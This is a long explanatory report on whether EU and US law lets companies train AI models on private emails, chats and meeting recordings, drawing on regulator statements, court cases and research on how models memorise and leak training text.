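In the European Union, a company that wants to train a model on people's messages needs a legal ground as well as a privacy setting. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting, storing and training on it. It would protect the news of Dana's surgery, but not Hallam's price, which falls under contracts and trade-secret law.

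The GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data. Three of them, which cover legal duties, public tasks and saving lives, rarely fit the training of a commercial model. The others are consent, a contract with the person, and the company's legitimate interests. Consent must be a deliberate choice, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count. A contract justifies only what the company must do to deliver the service, and a chatbot can answer Tom's question without training on it. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interests, as GitHub and Google do for the settings described earlier.

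The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company has to get through three steps:

1. **Purpose.** It names an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The Board gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users.
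2. **Necessity.** Using the data would serve that interest, and no less intrusive method would do. The amount of personal data also has to be proportionate.
3. **Balancing.** The rights and interests of the people in the data do not outweigh the company's. This depends on how private the data is, what could happen to those people, and whether they could reasonably expect the use.

A company that fails the balancing step can add protections and try again, but measures that the GDPR already requires don't count. People still have the right to object afterwards.

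### A chat with a chatbot

Suppose Tom, Priya and Dana work in Dublin. Tom uses his personal account to ask a chatbot for help with a complaint about a late train, and the company that runs the chatbot wants to train its next model on the conversation.

The company can easily state its purpose. To show necessity, it would have to explain why invented conversations, or conversations from paid volunteers, would not be enough. It could answer that real users ask things nobody would think to invent. That is plausible, but it is a better argument for using a sample of chats than for keeping all of them for years.

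The balancing step also looks manageable, because Tom typed the words himself, has an account with the company, and can refuse. However, the Board says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026, that giving people the required information is not enough by itself to show that they can reasonably expect a use of their data. A company with a clear notice, a setting that is easy to find and a short retention period would have a good case for training on Tom's complaint. The Board leaves regulators to decide each case.

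The case is much weaker if Tom asks about his blood-test results. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, and of data revealing things like ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a separate, stricter exception applies. Those exceptions include explicit consent and the person having plainly made the information public, but not legitimate interests. A setting that Tom never opened doesn't count as either. A company training on millions of chats would therefore have to filter out the health questions, which no filter can do completely, or ask for explicit consent.

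### An email in the same person's inbox

Suppose Tom connects an AI agent to his mailbox and asks when the Hallam order ships. The agent opens Priya's email to find out, and the company wants to train on what the agent read.

Its purpose is the same as before, but necessity is harder to show because developers already use the Enron emails and synthetic mailboxes. The balance changes even more, because neither Priya nor Dana has seen a notice, and neither can object to training she doesn't know about.

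The Board's draft guidelines cover web scraping, but they suggest how it might view this. One way they list to reduce the harm of scraping is to leave out posts that people can read only after logging in. An email to one colleague is more private than a post that any member of a social network can open.

The mention of Dana's surgery is also health data. The company would need explicit consent from Dana, not Tom, and would have to read the email to find out whom to ask.

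The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 also requires EU countries to forbid anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages without the consent of the users concerned, with exceptions such as authorised police work. It has no equivalent of the legitimate-interests ground, so an email provider that passed the three-step test could still break it. The law is less clear once a message has arrived. Tom is allowed to show Priya's email to a friend, and a company could argue that his agent is reading it on the same basis. That is a reasonable argument for letting the agent answer Tom, but a poor one for using Priya's words to improve a product for everybody else.

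### The plans that companies dropped

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission revealed that several companies had intended to train models on data extracted from private message services through agents or other "personalised intelligence" tools (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The Irish regulator is the lead EU supervisor for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It told the companies that such training was "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and did not comply with the GDPR. It said it had secured clear commitments that the training would not now happen.

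The statement is unusually firm, but it leaves out a lot of detail. It names no companies, and neither does Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. The regulator did not publish the commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether they expire, whether anyone will audit them, or what the penalty would be for breaking one. The regulator promised only to take further action where necessary.

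The scope of the commitments is also uncertain. Google's terms for connected apps, described earlier, distinguish between training on an inbox and training on the summaries and excerpts that Gemini makes from it. The regulator's phrase "data extracted from private message services" ought to cover a summary, but the wording of the commitments may differ. In its statement, the regulator does not say whether Google was one of the companies. It also does not discuss what happens when Tom pastes Priya's email into a chatbot himself.

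The regulator reported less progress on health data. Several companies had promised not to train on special category data, the GDPR's term for health and similarly sensitive information, but discussions were continuing. The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, but that is little help to Dana, who doesn't know that Tom uses an agent.

Unlike a formal decision, a statement like this gives a conclusion without the legal reasoning that a court could review, and a company that made no commitment could still contest it. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission describes its supervision work as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and aimed at changing products before they launch. The regulator got the commitments on AI agents after only weeks of engagement, whereas a formal inquiry could have taken years. However,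 the public has to take the result on trust.

### How Meta and LinkedIn went ahead

The same regulator had earlier considered Meta's plan to train a language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, which people had shared more widely. Meta told the regulator about the plan in March 2024 and paused it in June after the regulator raised concerns. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for the opinion described above because it wanted regulators across Europe to take the same position (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Meta revised its plan after the opinion came out and set 27 May 2025 as the new start date.

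A German consumer group sought an urgent order to stop Meta's training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025. The judges concluded, on a preliminary examination, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. They accepted that no less intrusive method would work equally well, and they gave weight to users' ability to object or to make their posts private. Because these were summary proceedings, the ruling did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

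LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it wanted to start training AI on members' data in November, and it made changes first. The table compares the two cases with the one from December 2026, using the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) and *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

| | Meta, 2025 | LinkedIn, 2025 | Unnamed companies, 2026 |
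|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Adults' public posts; private posts out of scope | Members' data, from a narrower range and period than first planned | Private messages that AI agents read |
| Main changes | Notices to all users, an easier objection form, longer notice, de-identification and filters | Clearer notices, a switch to refuse, better protection for under-18s, filters for sensitive content such as trade-union posts | The companies dropped the training |
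| Follow-up | Report due in October 2025 | Report due within five months of the start | The regulator says it will work to see the commitments upheld |
| Regulator's position | Meta had been responsive; monitoring continued | No further intervention necessary "at present" | "Not compliant with the GDPR" |

The regulator wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training. It said only that the changes had addressed its concerns well enough for now. LinkedIn therefore cannot cite an official finding that its training is lawful, and a court or another complaint could still reopen the question.

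European pressure got Meta's users an easier objection form, while King and colleagues found no clear way for its American users to refuse. But neither case is much of a precedent for training on private messages, because both involved people who had accounts and could receive a notice, and Meta's involved posts that anyone could see.

### Why consent fails on the open web

The Board's draft guidelines cover companies that scrape web pages from other people's sites or reuse collections scraped by others. They do not cover a company's use of its own users' data, so the general test applies to both Tom's chat and LinkedIn members' data.

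The Board thinks consent would "most probably" be unavailable as a ground for scraping. A scraper has no relationship with the people whose words it collects and can rarely identify them all to ask for consent. Neither publishing something nor the absence of a robots.txt file amounts to consent. This leaves legitimate interests as the main ground, and the guidelines give examples of how that test might turn out.

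People can reasonably expect AI developers to collect what they post on an open platform that warns its users about scraping, but not what they post on a platform that bans scraping and blocks crawlers. A company that gathers online voice recordings to build a voice generator without extra safeguards fails the test. A company would generally pass if it used only text that people had plainly made public, respected copyright objections, took steps against memorisation and made it easy for people to exercise their rights.

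In one example closer to workplace records, a developer wants to adapt a model using two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, whose names and email addresses it has. The Board says the developer must inform each of them, because contacting 5,000 known people is not a disproportionate effort. By the same reasoning, a European company that sold its staff's emails to an AI developer could hardly claim that telling the staff was impossible. The Board has not extended its example to such sales, but doing so would give employees more warning than the staff of an American startup that has closed usually get.

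The guidelines also offer a limited way around the ban on sensitive data. In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks similar reasoning could help a scraper that picks up health details by accident. The scraper's operator would have to filter out such details before collection, delete any found later, test the model against attempts to extract them, and monitor its output. The exception is a poor fit for email, which is private, unlike the pages a search engine indexes. A company that trains on people's mail also knows it will find illnesses, pregnancies and arguments about money.

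These rules are still a draft. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, the Board took comments until 30 October 2026 and may change the text before adopting a final version.

### If a model has already learned from the data

If a developer trained a model on Priya's email without a legal ground and the model is already in use, the legal consequences depend largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

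The Irish regulator put that question to the Board in 2024. Developers could argue that a model's weights are only numbers, not information about Dana. The Board rejected this as a general rule. It said that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that it is sometimes possible to get it back out. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
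- The chance of obtaining such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and they apply to every person in the training data. A model that reveals Dana's medical history would fail them even if it revealed nothing about a million other people. Some models fail by design, such as one adapted to mimic a particular person's voice.

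Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people can try unknown methods on it. The opinion predates the Board's 2026 guidelines on anonymisation, so it points regulators to a 2014 test of whether somebody could single out a person, link records about them or infer things about them. The developer has to document its case for anonymity, and the Board expects most such claims to need a thorough evaluation.

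The Board then distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too |
| Another company uses that model | It should have checked, in a way that fits the risk, that the developer did not build the model unlawfully |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect that use |

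A company that licenses a model cannot ignore where the model came from. The Board mentions checking the source of the data and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. Formal decisions are therefore useful to people outside the original dispute, because a customer can look up a ruling more easily than a private commitment from a company the regulator hasn't named.

The rule for anonymous models gives developers a strong reason to prevent leaks. It also means a developer could break the law in training, make the model anonymous and keep using it. Regulators could still penalise the original training, with measures that the Board says must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. But a modest fine may not deter a developer that gains years of use from the model.

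### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission said it would save €5 billion by 2029. Changes to the AI Act, which among other things requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, took effect in July 2026. The changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

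The Commission wanted a new article, 88c, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were sceptical. In March 2026, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Council of the EU, 2026). The governments had rejected the article by mid-April, and Agence Europe described the decision as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

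The provision was back within months as Article 88 bis. On 21 October, with Ireland chairing the negotiations, the governments agreed a position that included it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the German government's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on AI training.

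According to Cornelißen, the Council's version would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The balancing step would remain, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever legal ground the company relied on. Health and other sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally, and a company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, stop the model from revealing it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a more specific draft from the spring excluded data collected through prompts from this exception, so the exception would not have covered Tom's question about his blood test.

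The Council's proposed Article 25a could matter more for workplace records. Under it, data in which codes replace people's names would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. If a European airline sold its archive with Dana listed only as "Employee 2231", a buyer with no reasonable way to work out who she was might not have to follow the GDPR at all when training on her emails. The protection would return if the buyer passed the archive to somebody who could identify her. Any dispute would then be about what the buyer could find out, which experts also disagreed about in the Spirit sale.

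Supporters mainly argue that the change would cut costs and make the law clearer. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, so a clear rule would spare them disputes over whether they may. This should help small companies most, since they have fewer lawyers. When the article was missing from the Council's draft, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that most of the remaining reforms had moved into explanatory passages and guidance, which are not binding in the way a law's text is.

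Critics think the rule would favour companies in the balancing step. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the rule a "digital expropriation of Europeans". It argues that the rule would make AI uses lawful almost automatically, including uses of decades-old chats and of data about people who were never customers. It also points out that the safeguards the governments added already apply without the rule, and that the rule would mainly benefit the large American companies that hold the most data. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the milder claim that the rule risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

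EDRi's version is more convincing, because when a law names a use that can rest on legitimate interests, companies will cite it in disputes and regulators may become more reluctant to refuse. Companies would still have to weigh people's rights, since the Council's text keeps the legal ground in Article 6 of the GDPR, which contains the balancing test. A regulator could still conclude that training on private messages fails that test, and the ePrivacy Directive would still protect confidentiality. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European data protection authorities had concluded in February that the rule was unnecessary. They asked lawmakers who wanted to keep it to clarify the legitimate-interests assessment and the right to object, and to require more transparency.

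Workers' organisations have also objected. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) to reject the article because it would let technology companies train AI on data about pupils and teachers. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package would weaken employees' data protection rights.

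The European Parliament has not agreed its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the political camps as far apart. On 19 November a large coalition that included the French human rights league appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree on one, developers have to pass the existing test.

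## What does United States law allow?

An American company does not need a legal ground before it trains a model on people's messages, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws for particular kinds of records, such as medical, banking and school records, so protection depends on who holds the information. The health privacy law HIPAA would stop Dana's hospital from selling her surgery records to an AI developer without her permission. HIPAA doesn't cover Priya's email about the same operation, because the packaging firm wasn't treating Dana.

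More than 20 states have general privacy laws modelled on a bill introduced in Washington state in 2019, according to *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026). Washington has never passed one. Most of these laws don't cover people acting as employees, so a worker who objects to AI training usually has to rely on older rules about wiretapping, dishonest business practices and trade secrets.

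### Live conversations and stored messages

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without a court's approval, unless one of the people involved has agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* lists penalties of up to five years in prison and, for organisations, fines of up to $500,000. Victims can also sue. The Act protects communications while they are happening, so it could cover a tool that transcribes a video call as people speak, but it does little to stop a company from copying old email.

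Messages in storage fall under the Stored Communications Act. It prohibits unauthorised access to them, with an exception in the U.S. Code for access that the service provider authorises. It also prohibits a company that offers a service "to the public" from knowingly divulging what messages contain, as the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) sets out. Both provisions leave gaps for AI training:

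- If Google sold Tom's personal emails to another developer without consent, it would probably break the ban on divulging them.
- If Google trained its own model on them, it would be using its own access and giving the emails to nobody, so this Act probably wouldn't stop it. Google's promise not to do so would matter more.
- If the packaging firm sold its staff's emails from its own mail server, the ban would not apply, because the firm provides accounts to employees rather than the public.

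If a model repeated Tom's email to a stranger, that might count as divulging it. But the ban covers only knowing disclosure, and the developer would argue that the leak was accidental.

### Who has to agree to a recording?

If Tom uses an AI note-taker on a video call with Priya without telling her, his consent is enough under the federal rule. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. The most important is California, whose Invasion of Privacy Act lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

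The note-taker's maker can answer that its software is only a tool, like a tape recorder that belongs to Tom. California courts test that defence in two ways. Under the "extension" test, the maker counts as an outsider only if it uses the recording for its own purposes, while under the "capability" test it counts as one if it could do so. Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case about software that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that another federal court in California chose the same test in November 2025, in a suit against Invoca, which analyses calls to businesses.

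A maker that trains a model on recorded calls is clearly using them for its own purposes, so it is exposed to liability under both tests. A maker whose terms merely allow training may be exposed under the capability test. The safest design leaves the maker unable to reuse the recordings.

Under federal law, one person's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invading someone's privacy), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*. Courts disagree about how broadly this exception applies. In March 2026 a federal court in Washington state required a plan to commit a wrong separate from the interception itself, as Inside Class Actions' *Court dismisses federal wiretap claim premised on crime tort exception* (2026) explains. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts expand ECPA wiretapping liability through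 crime tort exception* describes two advertising cases in which Judge Illston applied the exception. For AI training, the question is whether putting Priya's words into a model wrongs her separately from recording them. It seems to, since Tom could have recorded the call for his own notes without anyone training on it.

A company may also fall outside the federal Act if it records in the ordinary course of providing a communications service. RingCentral's phone system transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics, and a patient sued. In January 2026 an Illinois federal court dismissed her claim because the analysis was part of the service RingCentral sold. The court also held that using call data to refine the company's AI was "at minimum incidental" to the service, according to Cahoy, a defence lawyer. That part of the ruling is hard to accept, because a phone system can transcribe calls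 without using them to improve its AI. The patient filed an amended complaint in February, according to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone*.

### The suits against Otter, Granola and Google

Otter's AI assistant joins video meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer never had an Otter account, but he says another participant's assistant recorded him. His case now combines four class actions in California. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include training speech-recognition and AI models on the recordings and making voiceprints that identify speakers. In its privacy policy, Otter made customers responsible for getting consent from their "co-workers, friends or other third parties", few of whom would read the policy. Otter also said there that it kept data as long as its purposes required, and elsewhere in the policy it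 listed AI training as one of those purposes. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to keeping conversations indefinitely.

On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed under the federal Wiretap Act, California's wiretap law and Illinois's biometric privacy law. Otter had argued that it acted only for the meeting host. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept conversations to develop its own models. She also accepted that the federal exception for wrongful purposes could apply, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. She dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to computers. The invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff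 who described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough.

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Otter did any of this. It still puts pressure on the company to settle. If an Otter bot records ten Californians who never agreed, and each person recorded counts as one violation, the damages under state law would be $50,000 for a single meeting.

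Granola's note-taker is harder to notice than one that sends a bot to the meeting, because it captures sound from the user's computer. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident who had never used it, sued on 30 July 2026. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, quote the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert other participants, but both are off by default. On its free and business plans, it trains on anonymised data unless each user turns this off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Granola also says it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used before you changed the setting."

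Users of Gmail, Chat and Meet have had less success against Google. They sued in November 2025, alleging that Google had secretly switched on Gemini in those products the month before. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown any concrete harm. They described what Gemini could have read but did not identify any of their own data that it had read. According to Wen, another defence lawyer, the judge added that they could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had seen no targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions based on their data.

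| Case | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Otter | Main wiretap, privacy and voiceprint claims going ahead since 13 August 2026 |
| Granola | Filed 30 July 2026; no ruling on the main claims |
| Google's Gemini | Dismissed 7 July 2026; the users filed an amended complaint, as reported on 18 August in MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) |

The Gemini ruling makes hidden training difficult to challenge. A person recorded by Otter can point to a bot in the meeting, but a Gmail user can't see what Google's systems did with a message unless the court lets the case continue and Google has to hand over its records.

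Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, sees the Otter ruling as an early clue to how courts will treat wiretap claims against ChatGPT and Grok. The makers of these chatbots have a better defence than Otter, since users knowingly type to the company's own product and the company can argue that it is a party to the conversation.

### Broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data people had already provided. This would break the promise under which the company collected the data.

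GitHub and Anthropic both told users about their changes beforehand, so neither change looks like a secret rewrite. A case against Figma, which makes design software, comes closer. Its customers allege that it changed its terms and enrolled them in "Content Training" by default. They had to sue under other laws because the FTC Act doesn't let individuals sue.

The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had turned on face recognition by default for most users of its photo-storage app while suggesting that it would ask first. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms derived from that data.

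Ordering a company to delete the trained model is a stronger remedy than deleting the data alone, which leaves the model in use. Granola's privacy policy says that nobody can extract data from a model after training. But the FTC imposed these orders on much smaller systems than ChatGPT. Destroying a leading chatbot over one wrongly obtained dataset would punish its users as well as its maker, so a regulator might prefer a fine or a narrower order.

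### What states give employees

State privacy laws generally leave out employees, and California's is the main exception. Since January 2023 its consumer privacy act has covered staff, job applicants and contractors of larger businesses. They can ask an employer what personal information it holds about them, ask it to delete some of that information, and tell it not to sell any of it.

Suppose Dana worked in California and wanted to keep the news of her surgery out of a model. Her right to deletion covers information that the company collected from her, so it wouldn't cover an email that Priya wrote. Her right to stop a sale is more useful because it covers information about her no matter who wrote it. But she would first have to learn that her employer was selling its email, and she generally couldn't sue if it ignored her request. The state's attorney general and privacy agency enforce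 most of the act.

The employer can also avoid these rights by de-identifying the emails. Under California law, data is de-identified if no one could reasonably link it to a particular person, the business publicly promises not to re-identify it, and any buyer accepts the same duty by contract. The right to stop a sale then no longer applies. This gives companies a good reason to remove names, but it also means Dana loses that right once her employer decides the emails are de-identified. California also requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but that law doesn't let people refuse to have their data used.

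Washington's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would close this gap by banning the sale of workers' records, even after de-identification. It would also restrict employers' use of staff messages to train their own models. The sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, told the Seattle Times that employers can now treat emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council argued that non-union workers need the same protection as unionized workers. Wilkins describes the Spirit Airlines sale as part of the motivation for the bill. EPIC argued in its brief in that case that if employers can sell worker data, they will "collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely".

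EPIC's argument is good because it applies even to companies that never sell their archives. An employer that expects its archive to be worth $10 million has a reason to keep old messages, and hackers and litigants could then reach them too.

Opponents have not yet made much of a public case against the Act, but business groups have objected to a different Washington bill, which would require public employers to bargain with unions over some uses of AI. Washington State Standard's *Washington lawmakers to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025) reports their arguments that the bill would shift too much power to workers and delay innovation. They could make both arguments against the Act, and could also object that a total ban would cover maintenance logs and other operational records, though lawmakers could avoid that by defining worker data narrowly.

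The bill's prospects are uncertain. The 2025 bargaining bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A separate proposal to limit electronic monitoring of staff did not pass the House that year, and its supporters brought back a revised version in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington advances bills regulating employer use of AI and electronic monitoring*. Washington's strong health privacy law, the My Health My Data Act, excludes people acting as employees, so it wouldn't help Dana either.

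### Who owns a work account?

An American employer usually controls its staff's work accounts because it pays for them and tells staff that it may read what they write. It also normally owns the copyright in anything they write as part of their jobs. Priya's firm could therefore probably train a model on her email without asking her, but it does not control everything in the archive.

Hallam's contract may require the firm to keep prices confidential, in which case Hallam could sue if those prices ended up in a training set. The firm could also lose the right to stop rivals from using its designs if it sold them to an AI developer without strict terms, because trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

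A union can negotiate limits that the law doesn't provide, as the flight attendants did at Spirit. Employers also generally have to bargain with a union over changes to working conditions, which may include new forms of recording. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

Legal privilege keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court. When an employee emails the company's lawyer, that privilege normally belongs to the company, not the employee. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that the trustee of a bankrupt corporation could give up the corporation's privilege. An employee who emailed the company's lawyer about an accident may therefore be unable to keep that email private after the company fails. An employee's emails with her own lawyer are safer. In 2010 New Jersey's highest court protected emails that a woman had sent her lawyer through her personal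 webmail, even though she had used a company laptop.

### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by users who were not parties to the lawsuit. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt, as were companies using the API under an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing.

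OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but in November the judge ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. The publishers reasonably answered that they couldn't measure how often ChatGPT reproduced articles by looking only at the chats in which it did. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

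The court limited who could see the sample, and removing identifying details helped, but neither measure gave users a choice. If Tom had pasted Priya's email into ChatGPT, her words could have reached a newspaper's lawyers. Email providers are under stricter limits and may not give message contents to someone suing in a civil case, even in response to a subpoena, according to EFF's *Privacy*. OpenAI, by contrast, was a defendant and had to produce records of its own product.

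Any company that keeps conversations for training takes on this risk, even if it never trains on them. AI note-takers add to the risk by creating transcripts of meetings that would otherwise have left no record. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns that it is still unclear how such notes will affect discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

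### What can an American or European worker prevent?

| What the worker wants | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning that an employer is selling old emails | Usually no right to it, though larger employers in California have to say what they collect and sell | The employer generally has to tell staff |
| To stop the sale | Through a union, or in California by refusing the sale of data that still identifies her | The employer needs a legal ground; she can object, and a regulator can intervene |
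| To stop a colleague's note-taker from training on her words | She can sue afterwards, with a stronger case in states that require everyone's consent | The maker needs a legal ground; she can complain to a regulator |
| To stop a chatbot from training on her own chats | She depends on the company's settings and promises | She can use the settings and also has a legal right to object |
| To stop training on properly anonymised records | No general right; Washington's bill would restrict it | Data protection law no longer applies |

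European workers have more power before the training happens, provided that they or a regulator find out about it. American workers' main advantage comes afterwards. Under California's wiretap law, a worker can claim $5,000 without proving that the recording caused her any damage, whereas under the GDPR she would have to show that the breach caused her some. Lawyers will take the California case because thousands of others can join it.

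## Do models memorise private text and give it away?

Models store some passages of their training text word for word, and researchers have recovered phone numbers, an email signature and almost all of a novel from them. Usually, though, a model keeps very little of what it was trained on, because one email among trillions of tokens barely changes the weights. The risk to a private message depends mainly on how often its contents appeared in training and how unusual they were.

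### Storing, repeating and detecting

A model memorises training data when it stores particular text from it in a way that lets somebody recover or detect that text. Learning to spell "Tuesday" doesn't count, because millions of documents contain the word.

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, test for it by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. This gives a yes or a no, but chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of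 the 50 correct tokens:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if every token has a 90% chance, *P* is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *P* is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. That requires an average of about 87% per token, which a model almost never reaches on a long passage it hasn't memorised.

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in the training data. The person doing it already has the text. In the simplest version, they measure how well the model predicts the text and, if it does so unusually well, guess that the model trained on it.

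If a model had trained on Priya's email, one of Hallam's competitors could use extraction to learn what Hallam pays. Membership inference could show that the packaging firm had sold its archive, but it would reveal nothing new about the email itself. It could be more harmful if the training data came from somewhere such as a fertility clinic, because confirming that a woman's letter was in the data would reveal that she was a patient.

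Some leaks involve no memorisation. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) distinguishes between text that a model reproduces from its weights and text that the surrounding software supplies, such as search results or earlier messages. If an assistant searches a shared mailbox and shows Priya's email to the wrong colleague, the access settings are at fault. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy is about more than memorisation, cites reports that Google's search engine had indexed ChatGPT conversations and 370,000 Grok conversations. Anyone could read these conversations without extracting anything from a model.

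### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had it write hundreds of thousands of passages. They picked 1,800 candidates by looking for passages that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller model or a file-compression program. OpenAI checked these against the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised.

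Most were dull, such as software licences and error logs, but 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One listed the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document. GPT-2 also combined unrelated memorised details. One output described a real murder and blamed it on a victim of a nightclub shooting that happened three years later.

The researchers also found a document that repeated web addresses between 8 and 359 times each. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every address that appeared 33 times or more. The smallest reproduced none without extra help.

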